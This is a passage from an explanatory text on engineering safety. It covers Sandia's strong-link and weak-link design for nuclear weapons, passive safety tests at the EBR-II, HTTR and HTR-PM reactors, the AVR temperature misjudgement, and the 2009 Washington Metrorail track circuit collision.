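Stevens, who ran Sandia's nuclear safety department from 1968, describes how Walske arrived at these figures. The old requirement was usually one in a million, without saying whether this was per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. If it was per weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 weapons would have about a one in 100 chance of an accidental detonation, which no politician could accept. Sandia's designers had actually meant one in a million per accident. Walske kept that figure for accidents and added the stricter one for everyday conditions, which brought the risk for 10,000 weapons down to one in 100,000. (That sum leaves out accidents. The US has recorded 32, and at the permitted rate that many would add about one in 30,000 if each involved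 a single weapon.)

The criteria were therefore a judgement about what the country would tolerate. Sandia's new safety department soon concluded that the accident records could not show that a weapon met them. By the reasoning used earlier for test hours, 32 accidents without a detonation support only a claim that the chance of detonation is below about one in 11 per accident. Supporting a claim of one in a million would take about three million accidents without a detonation. Even one in 11 is generous, because some of the 32 accidents involved bombs without their nuclear material, which could not have produced a nuclear explosion.

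The next accident might also be unlike any before it. In 1964 a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire. Wolfgang (2012) notes in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* that the designers had not anticipated extreme cold and intense heat in the same accident.

Calculation was no better. Stevens's staff had seen contractors' fault trees with probabilities well below one in a billion, like AECL's figure for the Therac-25, although nobody could have had the data to support them. To find out how hard an honest analysis would be, they invented an electric stove with switches roughly like those of an early nuclear weapon. They used Sandia's fastest scientific computer to look for every way the stove's circuits could go wrong, but there were far too many to examine.

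A few years later the US Army presented a numerical safety estimate for its missile defence system, SAFEGUARD. Stevens objected that the figure might be valid in normal conditions, but nobody could predict how the hardware would behave in an accident. Jack Hickman, one of his engineers, then found that a single fault, current from a large generator burning out a safety switch, could fire a missile's launch circuits.

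### The burned circuit boards

Stevens's department also began heating and damaging components to see how they responded. At first the engineers hoped to produce a handbook showing designers how each material behaves in a fire, like the information they already had for normal conditions. Stevens later called this goal naive.

Tests contradicted designers' assumption that a fire would make a weapon fail harmlessly. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) gives two examples of what designers had expected: soldered joints would come open, and a short circuit to ground would turn the weapon into a dud. But the plastics that insulate circuit boards char when they get hot enough, and the char conducts electricity. Every plastic coating that the engineers tested did this over some range of temperatures and heating times. A fire can therefore connect points that are separate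 in the circuit diagram. Melting could even bring together wires from opposite sides of the warhead.

One test used a circuit board from the W72, a weapon that had just entered production. A heavy current through a ground circuit charred the board and splattered it with metal, creating new electrical paths. Sandia's managers urged the government to halt production and recall the few units already built, and engineers added fuses to the design.

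These results suggested a different approach. Stevens writes that his group stopped asking how a system would behave in a fire and began asking whether it would behave "in the way we have predicted beforehand". The engineers had no hope of predicting what a thousand parts would do in a fire, so they looked for a design whose safety depended only on a few easily predicted facts, such as the temperature at which a particular metal melts.

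### Isolation, incompatibility, inoperability and independence

The outline of what Sandia now calls Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety existed by 1970. Donnell defines its aim, "assured safety", as a design that is safe whatever the accident, including accidents nobody thought of. In the terms used earlier, F is supposed to contain every accident. Since the machine is physically able to do the harm, it has to be designed so that a sufficiently bad accident leaves it unable to.

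*Isolation* means keeping energy away from the parts that could cause a detonation. A strong metal barrier surrounds these parts and blocks stray electricity. But the weapon has to work when the president orders its use, so there must be some way through the barrier.

*Incompatibility* means that only a signal unlike anything an accident might produce can open the way through. A *strong link* controls it. This mechanical switch stays locked until it receives a specific complex pattern called the unique signal, so a 28-volt supply won't open it. Nothing in the weapon stores the pattern, so an internal short circuit can't produce it, and the crew or the missile has to supply it from outside. A wrong pattern locks the strong link permanently. Wolfgang adds that designers should avoid operating the weapon with ordinary electrical supplies, such as the three-phase 440 volts common in industry.

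Marcus Craig, a Sandia manager quoted in Sandia Lab News' *Stronglinks* (2013), compares strong links to the doors of a vault. Engineers make them from mechanical parts because these behave predictably in accidents. Strong links are still complex, and one electrically operated model has 250 pieces that people assemble by hand, sometimes with a microscope and tweezers.

*Inoperability* covers accidents that the barrier cannot survive. The designers choose a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate, and make it fail early and irreversibly. This part, called a *weak link*, might contain a material that melts well below the temperature at which the barrier and the strong links fail. Wolfgang compares it to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which has to melt long before the steel around it does.

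*Independence* means having more than one set of these protections, so that the failure of one does not cause another to fail. According to Donnell, there are usually three safety subsystems, two for accidents and one for normal conditions.

### A crash, a power line and a fire

Wolfgang analyzes an accident in which a weapon in transit touches a fallen power line and the vehicle's fuel then catches fire. He assumes the crash has already disabled an ordinary safety switch inside the weapon, leaving two strong links and a weak link.

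| Stage | Strong links | Weak link | What prevents a detonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The power line touches the weapon | Locked | Working | The strong links block the current |
| The fire heats the weapon | Locked | Fails | The strong links block the current, and the weapon can no longer work |
| The fire goes on burning | May give way | Destroyed | The weapon can no longer work |

If the strong links gave way first, there would be a period in which the weapon still worked, the path to its detonators was open and a live power line was touching it. The same parts would have failed by the end of the fire, but in the wrong order. Wolfgang describes the right order as a "thermal race" between an ice cream bar and a steel lock, in which the ice cream has to lose its shape before the lock fails.

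Relying on the order in which the links fail means that nobody has to predict how much fuel a fire will have or when firefighters will arrive. Suppose that the weak link fails at 200°C and the strong links at 800°C (these numbers are invented), and that they heat up together. The strong links stay locked below 800°C, and any fire that heats them to 800°C must already have destroyed the weak link.

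This argument depends on the weak link and the strong link heating up together. A fire that heated one side of the weapon much faster than the other could in principle reverse the order in which they fail, so the designers have to establish for each weapon that the weak link fails first. Other kinds of damage need their own argument. Weaver writes that a weapon typically has at least a thermal weak link, and that the design approach encourages others for impact and crushing.

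The guarantee therefore holds even if the aircraft's wiring, cockpit switches, crew and ordinary circuit boards all do the wrong thing. Even the strong links can fail once the weak link has failed. The guarantee depends on the barrier and strong links until then, and on the weak link's melting point afterwards. It also depends on these parts being built correctly. Donnell points out that testing whether a finished part would survive an accident often destroys it, so the factory has to control materials and manufacturing closely instead.

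### Multiplying one in a thousand by one in a thousand

The Walske criteria still require a numerical probability of failure. Sandia claims a failure probability of one in 1,000 for each safety subsystem and multiplies these probabilities together. Two subsystems give one in a million, which meets the requirement for accidents, and three give one in a billion. Wolfgang explains that engineers would find it almost impossible to verify a one-in-a-million failure probability for a single device, because the tests would need far more parts than anyone would ever make for the weapons.

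Supporting even a failure probability of one in 1,000 by testing alone would take about 3,000 tests without a failure for each kind of accident, and most such tests destroy the part. Sandia Lab News reported in 2013 that the factory had just made its 1,000th strong link for the W76-1 warhead, after seven years of production. So the individual figures presumably rest on physics, simulation and engineering judgement, with some tests as a check.

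Multiplying the probabilities is a bigger problem because, as with the robot arm's controller and monitor, it is valid only if the failures are independent. If 5% of one subsystem's failures came from a cause that also defeated the other, the chance of both failing would be about one in 20,000, which is 50 times worse than the requirement. The designers can get near one in a million only if shared causes defeat both subsystems in fewer than one in a million accidents, and they split the system in two to avoid having to prove a probability that small.

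A fire is an obvious shared cause of failure because it heats both strong links at once, and Wolfgang accepts that their combined protection then drops to some unknown level. In a fire, the safety argument therefore relies on the weak link failing before the strong links do, rather than on multiplying the strong links' failure probabilities. This order of failure seems to be the strongest part of the design, and it depends very little on probability.

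For other accidents, the engineers need some way to argue for independence. Brewer (2014), in *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence*, admits that the textbook definition is little help, because checking it requires data on how often things fail together. Where there are no such data, independence is a judgement. Brewer suggests basing it on three kinds of difference between the subsystems:

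- *Function:* they use different types of energy, materials or mechanisms. In the W76-1, for example, one strong link works electrically and the other magnetically.
- *Time:* they have to operate at different moments or speeds. One interlock might need ten seconds to open, while a second, which has to open after it, locks again if nothing operates it within 0.3 seconds. A single jolt is unlikely to satisfy both.
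- *Physical separation:* they sit on different sides of a barrier, so that the same damage does not easily reach both.

Brewer also proposes a test in which analysts imagine changing the signal that opens one strong link. If the other link would need changing too, the two may share something. For each pair, analysts should also list the reasons why the failure of one would not change the probability that the other fails. This forces them to look for shared causes, but it can only find those that somebody thinks of. The Ariane 5 units would have failed such a test immediately because they were identical. The 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment might well have passed because different people had written them, but they failed together far too often for their failures to be independent.

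The one-in-a-million figure is therefore better understood as a design target than as a measurement. Stevens seems to have held roughly this view from the start. He wanted a safety argument that did not depend on probabilities. Engineers would put the safety hardware on a table, state how it would behave and invite sceptics to prove them wrong. He also negotiated an agreement with his counterpart at Sandia's Livermore site not to assign probabilities in nuclear safety analyses. Donnell, writing for Sandia four decades later, concedes that some aspects of real designs never reach the perfection that "assured safety" implies.

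### Always and never

The military wants a weapon that always works when the president orders its use and never detonates otherwise. These aims conflict, because any device that can block an accidental detonation can also block an intended one. If three extra switches each work 999 times in 1,000, about three weapons in 1,000 will fail because of them. When Sandia's engineers proposed adding sensing switches to missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that the switches would make the warheads less reliable. The engineers called the devices "goofproofers", and Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

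Walske's definitions do not require a weapon to work after an accident, so a weak link that disables a burning bomb does not violate the reliability requirement. The links conflict with that requirement only through the risk that a strong link jams or a weak link fails in normal use. Manufacturers can reduce that risk by testing parts in ordinary conditions, which is much easier than testing them in every possible fire.

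Keeping the bombs ready for use caused more trouble than reliability did. The B61-5, the first bomb with the new safety hardware, went on alert in Europe under old F-4 aircraft that had no equipment to send the unique signal in flight. Stevens argued that the loading crew should send the signal on the ground, as late as possible. Instead, the Air Force used a switch on the bomb's case to bypass the strong link during loading, and left it bypassed for the whole period of alert. The strong link worked, but the guarantee also depended on people leaving it in the circuit, so the bombs were on alert without one of their two protections against accidental detonation.

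Older weapons went much longer without any of this hardware. Almost every weapon in the 1970s stockpile needed some alteration to meet the new standard, and neither the Pentagon nor the laboratories wanted to pay for it, so the design spread mainly as new weapons replaced old ones. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, wrote a letter calling for seven types of air-delivered weapon to be retired or modified. His colleagues showed burned circuit boards to officials in Washington, some of whom "reacted so angrily", Stevens writes, "that their comments defied reason". Only about half the stockpile had the new design by 1990, more than 20 years after engineers first recommended it. That year Defense Secretary Dick Cheney permanently banned the military from loading one of the older weapons, a short-range missile, on alert bombers in peacetime.

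Officials had an argument for waiting: no weapon had ever detonated by accident, money was limited, and replacements were on the way. But the clean record was weak evidence of safety, for the reasons Sandia's engineers had worked out in 1968, and it included the Goldsboro accident. Before that accident, Sandia had designed a modification that would have made the bomb respond better, but the Air Force had not yet installed the kits, which already existed. Stevens knew of no procedure for checking whether safety modifications reached the weapons on time.

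Specialists have since become fairly relaxed about weapon safety. At a 2012 workshop on the US stockpile, one participant said safety "is not something I lose sleep over". The participants worried more about cost, security, and command and control.

### A valid order given in error

The design prevents one specific unsafe action, a nuclear detonation without the proper signals, but it does not prevent every kind of harm an accident can cause. The B-52 crashes at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and Thule, Greenland, in 1968 caused no nuclear explosion, but both scattered radioactive material. At Palomares the conventional explosive in two bombs went off, and the US removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. Walske separately required that an explosion starting at a single point in the conventional explosive have less than a one in a million chance of causing a nuclear detonation.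 A strong link does not reduce that risk, because the explosive can go off without any signal.

A strong link also cannot block a mistaken order, because it opens whenever it receives the right pattern, whatever the reason for sending it. Donnell describes this pattern, the unique signal, as an unambiguous indication of human intent. It may well be, but people can intend to use a weapon because a radar screen is wrong.

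Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, calls the principles of isolation, incompatibility and inoperability "brilliant" and credits their success partly to simple mechanical parts and the absence of software. She is much less confident about the systems that pass on commands, because these can cause a disaster even when every component works as specified. Her examples come from an analysis of the US missile defence system, presented in fictionalised form. That system's interceptors destroy missiles by collision and carry no nuclear warheads, but the same kinds of error could arise in nuclear command systems.

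In one scenario, an operator turns off all the rules the software uses to decide that a target is no longer active. Old targets then stay on the list indefinitely, so if somebody enters "weapons free" by mistake, the system immediately enables firing even though no threat is present. In another, the launch station has just switched from simulators to live interceptors, and a command meant for a test arrives before the fire-control computer is notified of the change. In a third, a command to enable firing and a later command to cancel it travel by different channels and may arrive in the wrong order.

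Spare computers would not prevent the first two errors, because no part failed in either case. Leveson wants engineers to look for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances, work out how the system could issue them, and change the design. She would apply the same analysis whether an operator makes a mistake or an intruder tricks the operator into making one. She also wants nuclear command systems to use hardware instead of software where hardware offers better assurance. Leveson would exclude AI from these systems, because she thinks nobody can provide adequate grounds for trusting it. She doubts the Pentagon will agree, given its preference for complexity.

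## Reactors tested with their safety systems switched off

A fire that melts a bomb's weak link permanently disables the bomb. Heat also protects some nuclear reactors, but without permanently disabling them. As the core gets hotter, the fission rate falls without any sensor, control rod or operator having to act. On 3 April 1986, engineers in Idaho twice used this effect to shut down the EBR-II reactor from full power without damaging it.

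The unsafe state is fuel hot enough to melt or release its radioactive contents. Reactors normally prevent this with pumps that carry heat away and a *scram*, an emergency shutdown that sends neutron-absorbing control rods into the core. Engineers in the US, Japan and China have disabled some of these protections on running reactors to see whether the fuel would stay cool enough. They disabled different protections, so their results support different claims.

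### How heat slows a chain reaction

At steady power, each fission causes on average exactly one more. A fission releases two or three neutrons, and the surplus ones escape from the core or end up in nuclei that don't split. If the losses increase even slightly, the power falls.

Heating increases neutron losses in two main ways. The fuel, coolant and steel supports expand, so more neutrons escape from the core. This effect dominates in EBR-II. The other effect, *Doppler broadening*, matters more in the Japanese and Chinese reactors. Uranium-238, a form of uranium that rarely splits, absorbs neutrons of certain speeds, and the range of speeds widens as its nuclei vibrate faster. Not every reactor has such reliable feedback. At Chernobyl, three weeks after the Idaho tests, extra steam in the core raised the power.

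A reactor keeps producing heat after fission stops because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive. Their decay produces about 6% of full power just after shutdown and roughly half a percent a day later. At Fukushima in 2011, the control rods went in correctly, but the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling and three cores melted. A passive design therefore has to both reduce fission and remove the decay heat.

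### The two tests at EBR-II

EBR-II was a small experimental power station that Argonne National Laboratory ran from 1964. It made about 20 MW of electricity from 62.5 MW of heat. The core sat in a large pool of liquid sodium. Two main pumps pushed the sodium past the fuel, and a second sodium loop carried the heat to the steam plant.

One test simulated the loss of the pumps. The operators bypassed the trips that would normally trigger an emergency shutdown when the flow dropped or the coolant leaving the fuel got too hot (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987, *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests*). They then cut the power to the pumps. The core temperature rose substantially, peaked after about 90 seconds and then fell as the fission power declined towards zero (Chang, Mohr and colleagues, *Plant Inherent Control Testing in EBR-II*).

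The other test simulated the loss of the steam plant. The operators stopped the second sodium loop and reversed the voltage on its pump to cancel the natural flow. They also blocked the automatic opening of the backup coolers. This time they left the normal scram trips armed, because they expected the core to get no hotter than it was at full power. The sodium entering the core warmed by about 45°C, which nearly stopped fission, and the sodium leaving it cooled from the start.

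The engineers limited the risk of the pump test in two ways. They installed a special scram that would have acted if thermometers inside the core had read too high. They also cut the power to the motors that move the control rods, while leaving the rods free to go in during a scram, because their calculations had shown that a rod moving out by mistake at low flow could easily overpower the feedback. In the terms used earlier, F included the loss of pumping without a scram, but not that loss combined with a rod moving out by mistake.

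F also left out pumps that stop abruptly. Fission takes time to die down, so the flow has to fade gradually. The engineers rebuilt the pump controls so that the spinning mass of the motor-generator sets would keep the pumps turning for longer. They forecast that, at full power, the metal tubes around the hottest fuel would reach at most 604°C if the pumps took 600 seconds to stop, 672°C if they took 300 seconds, and 802°C if they took 95 seconds in a simulated blackout with a small auxiliary pump on battery power. A faster stop from high power would have needed the special scram. The only likely cause the engineers found for both pumps stopping quickly was a loss of power to the whole site, which the spinning mass protects against. The spinning mass and the natural circulation of the sodium both belong to the trusted part.

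### Why a small rise in temperature was enough

Chang and colleagues give an equation for where the power settles when the rods don't move. Let P be the power and W the coolant flow, both as fractions of their normal values, and let ΔT be the increase in the temperature of the sodium entering the core. Rearranged so that A, B and C are positive, the equation is

A(1 − P) + B(1 − P/W) = C ΔT.

The left side is the boost to the chain reaction as the power falls. Part of it comes from the fuel cooling down (A), and part from the sodium picking up less heat on its way through the core (B). The right side is the loss from hotter sodium coming in. In the steam-plant test the flow through the core stayed normal, so W = 1. Setting P to zero gives the warming needed to stop fission:

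ΔT = (A + B)/C = 0.30/0.0072 ≈ 42°C,

using the values that Planchon and colleagues measured. This is close to the 45°C that Chang and colleagues report.

In the pump test the incoming sodium hardly warmed, so ΔT is roughly zero and

P/W = 1 + (A/B)(1 − P).

The sodium normally heats up by 102°C as it crosses the core, and the ratio P/W determines the size of this rise. At EBR-II, B made up at least 85% of the total, so A/B was at most about 0.18. Once the first peak has passed, the sodium should therefore leave the core no more than about 18°C hotter than usual, however low the power gets.

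A is small because EBR-II's fuel was a metal alloy. Metal conducts heat well, so the fuel runs only slightly hotter than the sodium and cools only a little when the power drops. Most reactors use uranium oxide, which conducts heat poorly and gets much hotter inside. It therefore boosts the chain reaction more as it cools, and the coolant has to heat up further to cancel this. If A were as large as B, the sodium would heat up by 204°C instead of 102°C. The engineers could switch off the scram at EBR-II largely because metal fuel had been chosen decades earlier.

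### Forecasts made before the tests

Critics had objected that nobody could prove this kind of safety by experiment without risking serious damage to a reactor. The Argonne team answered them by starting with milder tests and working up to full power. During normal running they varied the coolant flow by up to 30% and changed the temperature of the incoming sodium to measure the feedback directly. In May 1985 they ran six pump tests, starting from a sixth of full power. They calculated the temperatures before each test, then compared them with the measurements and accounted for any differences before going further. Shortly before the full-power tests they repeated the calculations for the fuel actually in the core.

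In the pump tests from full power, the temperature measured near the top of the core agreed well with the predicted curve, and the changes in the steam-plant test were as mild as the team had expected.

Counting successes alone, the two passes are almost worthless as evidence, because by the earlier arithmetic they rule out only failure rates above about 78%. But the team had predicted how the temperature would change from second to second, and a seriously wrong model would very probably have gotten those changes wrong. Stevens wanted this kind of evidence at Sandia.

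Thermal expansion is also smooth, so a model that is accurate at 16.7%, 50% and 70% of full power is unlikely to be far off at 100%. Testing software at a few points doesn't give the same assurance, as the Therac-25's counter showed.

### Japan's HTTR

The HTTR, a 30 MW research reactor at Oarai in Japan, uses helium coolant and has a core of graphite blocks. Its fuel consists of particles about a millimetre across, each a grain of uranium oxide coated in four layers of carbon and silicon carbide. The layers hold in the radioactive products of fission and can survive temperatures that would destroy ordinary fuel.

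*Success of Safety Demonstration Test in HTTR* (JAEA, 2024) announced a test that the Japan Atomic Energy Agency began on 27 March that year. Operators stopped all three helium circulators while the reactor was at full power, with the control rods locked in their running positions. *Achievement of Safety Demonstration Tests Using HTTR* (Nagasumi, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) reports that a special operating mode delayed two automatic scrams, for low flow and low pressure difference, by 17 hours, and raised the temperature at which a third would act. The operators could still scram the reactor by hand.

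The power fell below 1% in about 13 minutes. After roughly 14 hours the chain reaction started again, because the core had cooled and much of its xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, had decayed. The power peaked at about 2.5% and then settled near 1.2%, or 0.36 MW. The feedback should produce this restart. If the core gets too cool, fission resumes and settles at the level where the heat it adds balances the heat that escapes.

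The team's computer model correctly predicted the initial drop in power and a restart after more than ten hours, but its prediction that the power would settle below 1% was too low. The power was probably higher because the core lost heat faster than the model assumed. The operators ended the test by inserting the rods after 16.5 hours, only about two and a half hours after the restart. According to the model, the core would then have warmed slowly without exceeding the fuel's design limit of 1,600°C. Fuel temperatures during the test were also calculated. JAEA's *Experiment to Demonstrate That HTGR Stabilizes the Safety State* (2025) gives about 800°C once the power had dropped.

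The test also left one cooling system on. Water-filled panels around the reactor vessel carried away about 0.7 MW, and *Study on the Influence of Ambient Temperature and RPV Temperature* (2025) notes that pumps drive the water through them. OECD NEA's *LOFC*, an account of the international project behind the tests, lists another run in which the operators also switched off the panels. That run started from 9 MW, so no experiment has shown that the HTTR can do without both systems at its full power of 30 MW.

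In the 2000s the team had also tested what happens when a rod moves out, the fault that worried the engineers at EBR-II. At 80% power they pulled only the central pair of rods out, by up to 40 millimetres. The power jumped, fell back and settled somewhat above its starting level. That result applies to small errors, but a rod that came all the way out would add much more power.

### China's HTR-PM

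The HTR-PM in Shandong is a commercial plant with two reactors that share a turbine. It uses coated particles like the HTTR's, but they are held in graphite balls the size of billiard balls, which move slowly down through the core. Tsinghua University, whose engineers designed the plant, says the tests took place on 13 August and 1 September 2023, one on each reactor while it was producing 200 MW of heat.

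The engineers cut the power to the helium blower and the feedwater pump. According to *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, by GRS, Germany's technical safety organisation for nuclear plants, they also isolated the steam generators, which triggered a scram. The tests showed that decay heat can escape from a commercial-sized core without power. They did not show that feedback alone can stop fission in this reactor, because the shutdown rods dropped, but removing decay heat is arguably the harder problem. Duckett reports in *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test* that the temperature peaked at around 900°C, against a fuel limit of 1,620°C, and that monitoring lasted 50 hours.

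The heat passes from the reactor vessel to water-filled panels, and natural circulation carries the warm water up to a cooling tower. Any two of the three cooling loops can remove the 1.2 MW that the design requires. Decay heat starts at about ten times that figure, so the graphite has to absorb much of the difference for roughly the first half-day.

| Test | What the engineers disabled | Control rods | What still worked |
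|---|---|---|---|
| EBR-II, pumps | Main pumps and the usual scrams for that failure | Did not move | Special scram, slow pump run-down |
| EBR-II, steam plant | Heat removal, backup coolers | Did not move | Normal scrams, main pumps |
| HTTR, 30 MW | Circulators, rod movement, some automatic scrams | Did not move until the end | Manual scram, pumped water panels |
| HTR-PM | Blower, feedwater pump, steam generators | Dropped | Scram, unpowered water panels |

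The *Study on the Influence of Ambient Temperature and RPV Temperature* used a computer model to look for weather that would make even the unpowered panels fail. Two loops could handle extremely high vessel temperatures without boiling. Cold was more of a problem, because the water can freeze and crack the pipes if the reactor is running cool in winter. Operators might then have to take one or even all three loops out of service. The cooling needs no pump, but it does depend on people to monitor the temperature and put the loops back in service.

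### The reactor that was hotter than its designers thought

Germany's AVR, which ran from 1967 to 1988, was the first reactor to use fuel balls. *Preparation, conduct, and experimental results of the AVR loss-of-coolant accident simulation test* describes a simulated loss of coolant that the reactor withstood safely. But for most of the years it ran, its operators were wrong about how hot it was.

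Fixed thermometers cannot survive in a bed of moving balls, so the operators relied on calculations, which gave a maximum temperature of about 1,070°C when the helium came out at 950°C. In 1986 they dropped in 190 graphite balls containing wires that melt at different temperatures. Moormann (2009), in *AVR prototype pebble bed reactor*, reports that every ball recovered from the outer part of the core had been hotter than the calculated maximum. In nearly a third of these, all the wires had melted, so the balls had reached more than 1,280°C. The first results took 15 months, and the operators then had to run the reactor much cooler.

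Moormann suspects that the balls packed more tightly in some places and blocked the helium. PBMR, a South African company developing a similar reactor, replied in Nuclear Engineering International that the calculations were wrong mostly because they ignored helium that flowed around the core instead of through it. Moormann agrees that some calculations left this flow out, but thinks it explains only 40 to 70 degrees. PBMR said its detailed model matched the AVR measurements well, but the company built that model two decades after the measurements, so the match is weaker evidence than Argonne's forecasts. On either account, the safety case had relied on a wrong temperature for years, and the operators found out only because they measured it.

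### Air, water and the missing containment

GRS accepts that the HTR-PM's core cannot melt in the accidents its designers considered, but objects to calling the whole reactor "inherently safe". It cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's advice against using the phrase without qualification, and Kletz's followers share this caution. The reactor still contains radioactive material, and causes other than heat can release it.

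Air can oxidise the hot graphite and considerably damage the core. GRS considers this relatively unlikely, because a large early inflow requires two simultaneous leaks, which let air rise through the core as in a chimney. Water is harder to rule out, because the steam generator holds its water at a higher pressure than the helium, so a leak pushes water towards the core. The water then corrodes the graphite, speeds up the chain reaction and may force the safety valves open.

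The best answer to the concern about water leaks is a simulation of a German design from which the HTR-PM descends. Zhang, Dong and Scherer (2005), in *Assessments of Water Ingress Accidents in a Modular High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor*, found that severe leaks would cause a fast rise in power, but that the feedback would counter it and keep the fuel below 1,600°C. They estimated that about 3,000 kilograms of water could get in. Releasing the pressure on the water side helps limit the inflow, because it makes the feedwater pump lose suction and stop. The HTR-PM's designers likewise included pressure relief and a way to isolate the steam generator, and placed the generator lower than the core. The generator's position is a passive safeguard, but pressure relief and isolation presumably depend on valves.

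The HTR-PM also lacks the strong, leak-tight building that surrounds most modern reactors. In *Experts voice safety concerns about new pebble-bed nuclear reactors* (2018), Moormann and two MIT researchers, Scott Kemp and Ju Li, criticised this and the lack of a spare powered cooling system. Supporters of the design rely on the particles' coatings to hold the radioactive material. PBMR argued that a sealed building could make an accident worse by trapping gas too hot and pressurised to filter. It preferred to release the first burst of gas through a filter and then close the building.

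That argument works only if the first burst is fairly clean. At the AVR, the helium circuit had collected dust carrying several percent of a core's worth of radioactive strontium and caesium. Moormann mostly blames the high temperatures, while PBMR blames batches of bad fuel. Newer particles are better, but both explanations are reasons to want a backup. The trusted part of the HTR-PM includes the coatings on billions of particles, which the factory must make correctly and the operators must keep cool enough during normal operation.

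### What the property costs

EBR-II did not need a large core, because sodium carries heat away so well. But sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, hazards the reactor's designers accepted to reduce the risk of overheating.

The gas-cooled reactors pay in size. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone* quotes the HTR-PM's designers, who give its power density as 3.2 MW per cubic metre, about a thirtieth of that of an ordinary pressurised water reactor. A rough calculation shows why it has to be so low. In a long cylinder that produces q watts of heat per cubic metre, the centre is hotter than the edge by

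ΔT = qR²/4k,

where R is the radius and k measures how well the material conducts heat. Take decay heat at half a percent of full power, so that q is 16,000, with a radius of 1.5 metres and a k of 15 (a round number for illustration). The centre is then 600°C hotter than the edge. At thirty times the power density the formula gives 18,000°C, so the core would melt long before reaching a steady state. Doubling the radius instead gives 2,400°C, which is also far too hot.

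Designers therefore can't make these reactors much more powerful by making them denser or wider. Dong (2025), in *Featured article on Nature Communications*, puts the usual limit at around 200 MW of heat per reactor and recommends connecting many of them to shared turbines. It would take fifteen to match one large conventional reactor, which produces about 3,000 MW of heat. The HTR-PM's designers estimate that its electricity costs about 20% more than a conventional nuclear plant's, and they expect mass production to eliminate the difference.

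## A fail-safe railway signal that failed dangerously

One unsafe action on a railway is sending a train into a section of track that another train occupies. Many railways detect trains with the *track circuit*. Engineers divide the line into sections and pass an electrical signal along the rails of each one. If the signal reaches a receiver at the far end, it raises a relay (an electrically operated switch), and the section reads as clear. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal, so the relay drops and the section reads as occupied.

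A broken wire, a dead power supply or a failed transmitter also stops the signal, so the section reads as occupied and traffic halts. The designers did not have to predict each of these failures, because they all weaken the signal, just as anything that cuts a lift's cable removes its tension.

Let s be the strength of the signal that arrives through the rails, n the strength of anything else that looks the same to the receiver, and θ the level at which the relay rises. The section reads as clear when

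s + n ≥ θ.

A train brings s close to zero, so the circuit detects the train as long as n stays below θ. Any number of failures that only reduce s are harmless, but a failure that increases n can prevent the circuit from detecting a train.

Washington's Metrorail has about 3,000 track circuits, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board report *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010). Each uses an audio tone that pulses at a set rate, so ordinary electrical noise is unlikely to raise the relay. The same equipment sends speed commands through the rails to any train it detects. A second fail-safe rule is that a train receiving no command has to stop. In automatic mode, the train follows the commands by itself while an operator watches.

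### Fort Totten, 22 June 2009

Five days before the accident, a crew replaced one of the devices that connect a track circuit near Fort Totten station to the rails. The new device had slightly different electrical properties, and the crew had to raise the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%, well within the design limits, before the relay would rise. But the transmitter's transistors were producing bursts of unwanted signal, called *parasitic oscillation*. At the new setting, the bursts were strong enough to reach the receiver through the metal equipment rack, without passing through the rails. The receiver responded to them as if they were the signal from the track, so the relay stayed up even when a train was there.

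The circuit detected trains again when investigators raised the power to 60%, and it also detected them at 30%. Like the Therac-25's counter, it failed only at particular values.

For five days the circuit missed almost every train, but nobody reported it because the trains still made it through the section. Each one lost its speed command, began to slow, and coasted into the next section, where the equipment detected it and sent a new command. Operators were used to losing commands briefly in heavy traffic.

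On the afternoon of 22 June, train 214 entered the section at about 25 mph, below its limit of 45. Its operator was driving manually and had been slowing for another train ahead. When the speed command disappeared, the second fail-safe rule stopped the train, as designed, but in a section where the first rule was not working. The section was 225 metres long, enough to hold all six cars, so the neighbouring circuits did not detect the train either.

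| Time (pm) | Train 214, in front | Train 112, behind |
|---|---|---|
| 4:56:41 | Approaching the faulty section | Receives a 0 mph command and brakes |
| 4:57:03 | Entering the faulty section | Stops |
| 4:57:19 | Stationary and undetected | Stationary |
| 4:57:20 | Stationary and undetected | Receives a 55 mph command and accelerates |
| 4:57:39 | Disappears from the controllers' screens | About 560 metres away |
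| 4:58:08 | Pushed forward about 3 metres | Hits train 214 at about 49 mph |

Train 112 was in automatic mode. The equipment calculated speed commands only from the track circuits' current readings and kept no record of earlier ones. Once the section ahead read as clear, the equipment sent train 112 a command to go, although no other track circuit had detected train 214.

A curve and a fence hid the stopped train, train 214, until train 112 was close. Train 112's operator pressed the emergency brake, but the NTSB calculated that she would have hit train 214 at 24 mph even if she had braked as soon as it came into full view. The collision killed her and eight passengers, and emergency crews took 52 people to hospital. Most of train 112's front car was crushed. The car belonged to an old series, and in 2006 the NTSB had urged the operating agency, WMATA, to retire those cars early or strengthen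 them.

### The warning in 2005

A very similar failure had nearly caused two collisions in one evening, on 7 June 2005, in a tunnel near Rosslyn station. A track circuit failed to detect a stopped train, but the operator of the train behind saw it and stopped about 15 metres away. That second train then moved up into the same section and also went undetected. The operator of the next train stopped about 6 metres short of it. WMATA's signal engineers learned of this only because one of them, working on a different fault, overheard somebody mention it.

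The engineers suspected a short circuit between two cables. When they cut the tie that held the cables together, the track circuit began to detect trains again, so they could not confirm the theory. They replaced every component, and one engineer kept the old modules in his office. His analyser could not measure frequencies high enough to show parasitic oscillation. Investigators found the oscillation when they tested the same modules in 2009.

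The engineers did learn how to catch such a fault. Technicians test a track circuit by laying a *shunt*, a conductor that imitates an axle, across the rails and checking that the relay drops. The usual procedure was to place one shunt about 3 metres from the transmitter. The faulty Rosslyn circuit had passed at both ends and failed in the middle, so a bulletin issued that month required a test in the middle as well. After the Fort Totten collision, investigators tested the faulty circuit there at both ends and in the middle. It detected the shunt near the transmitter, missed it in the middle, and detected it only intermittently at the other end.

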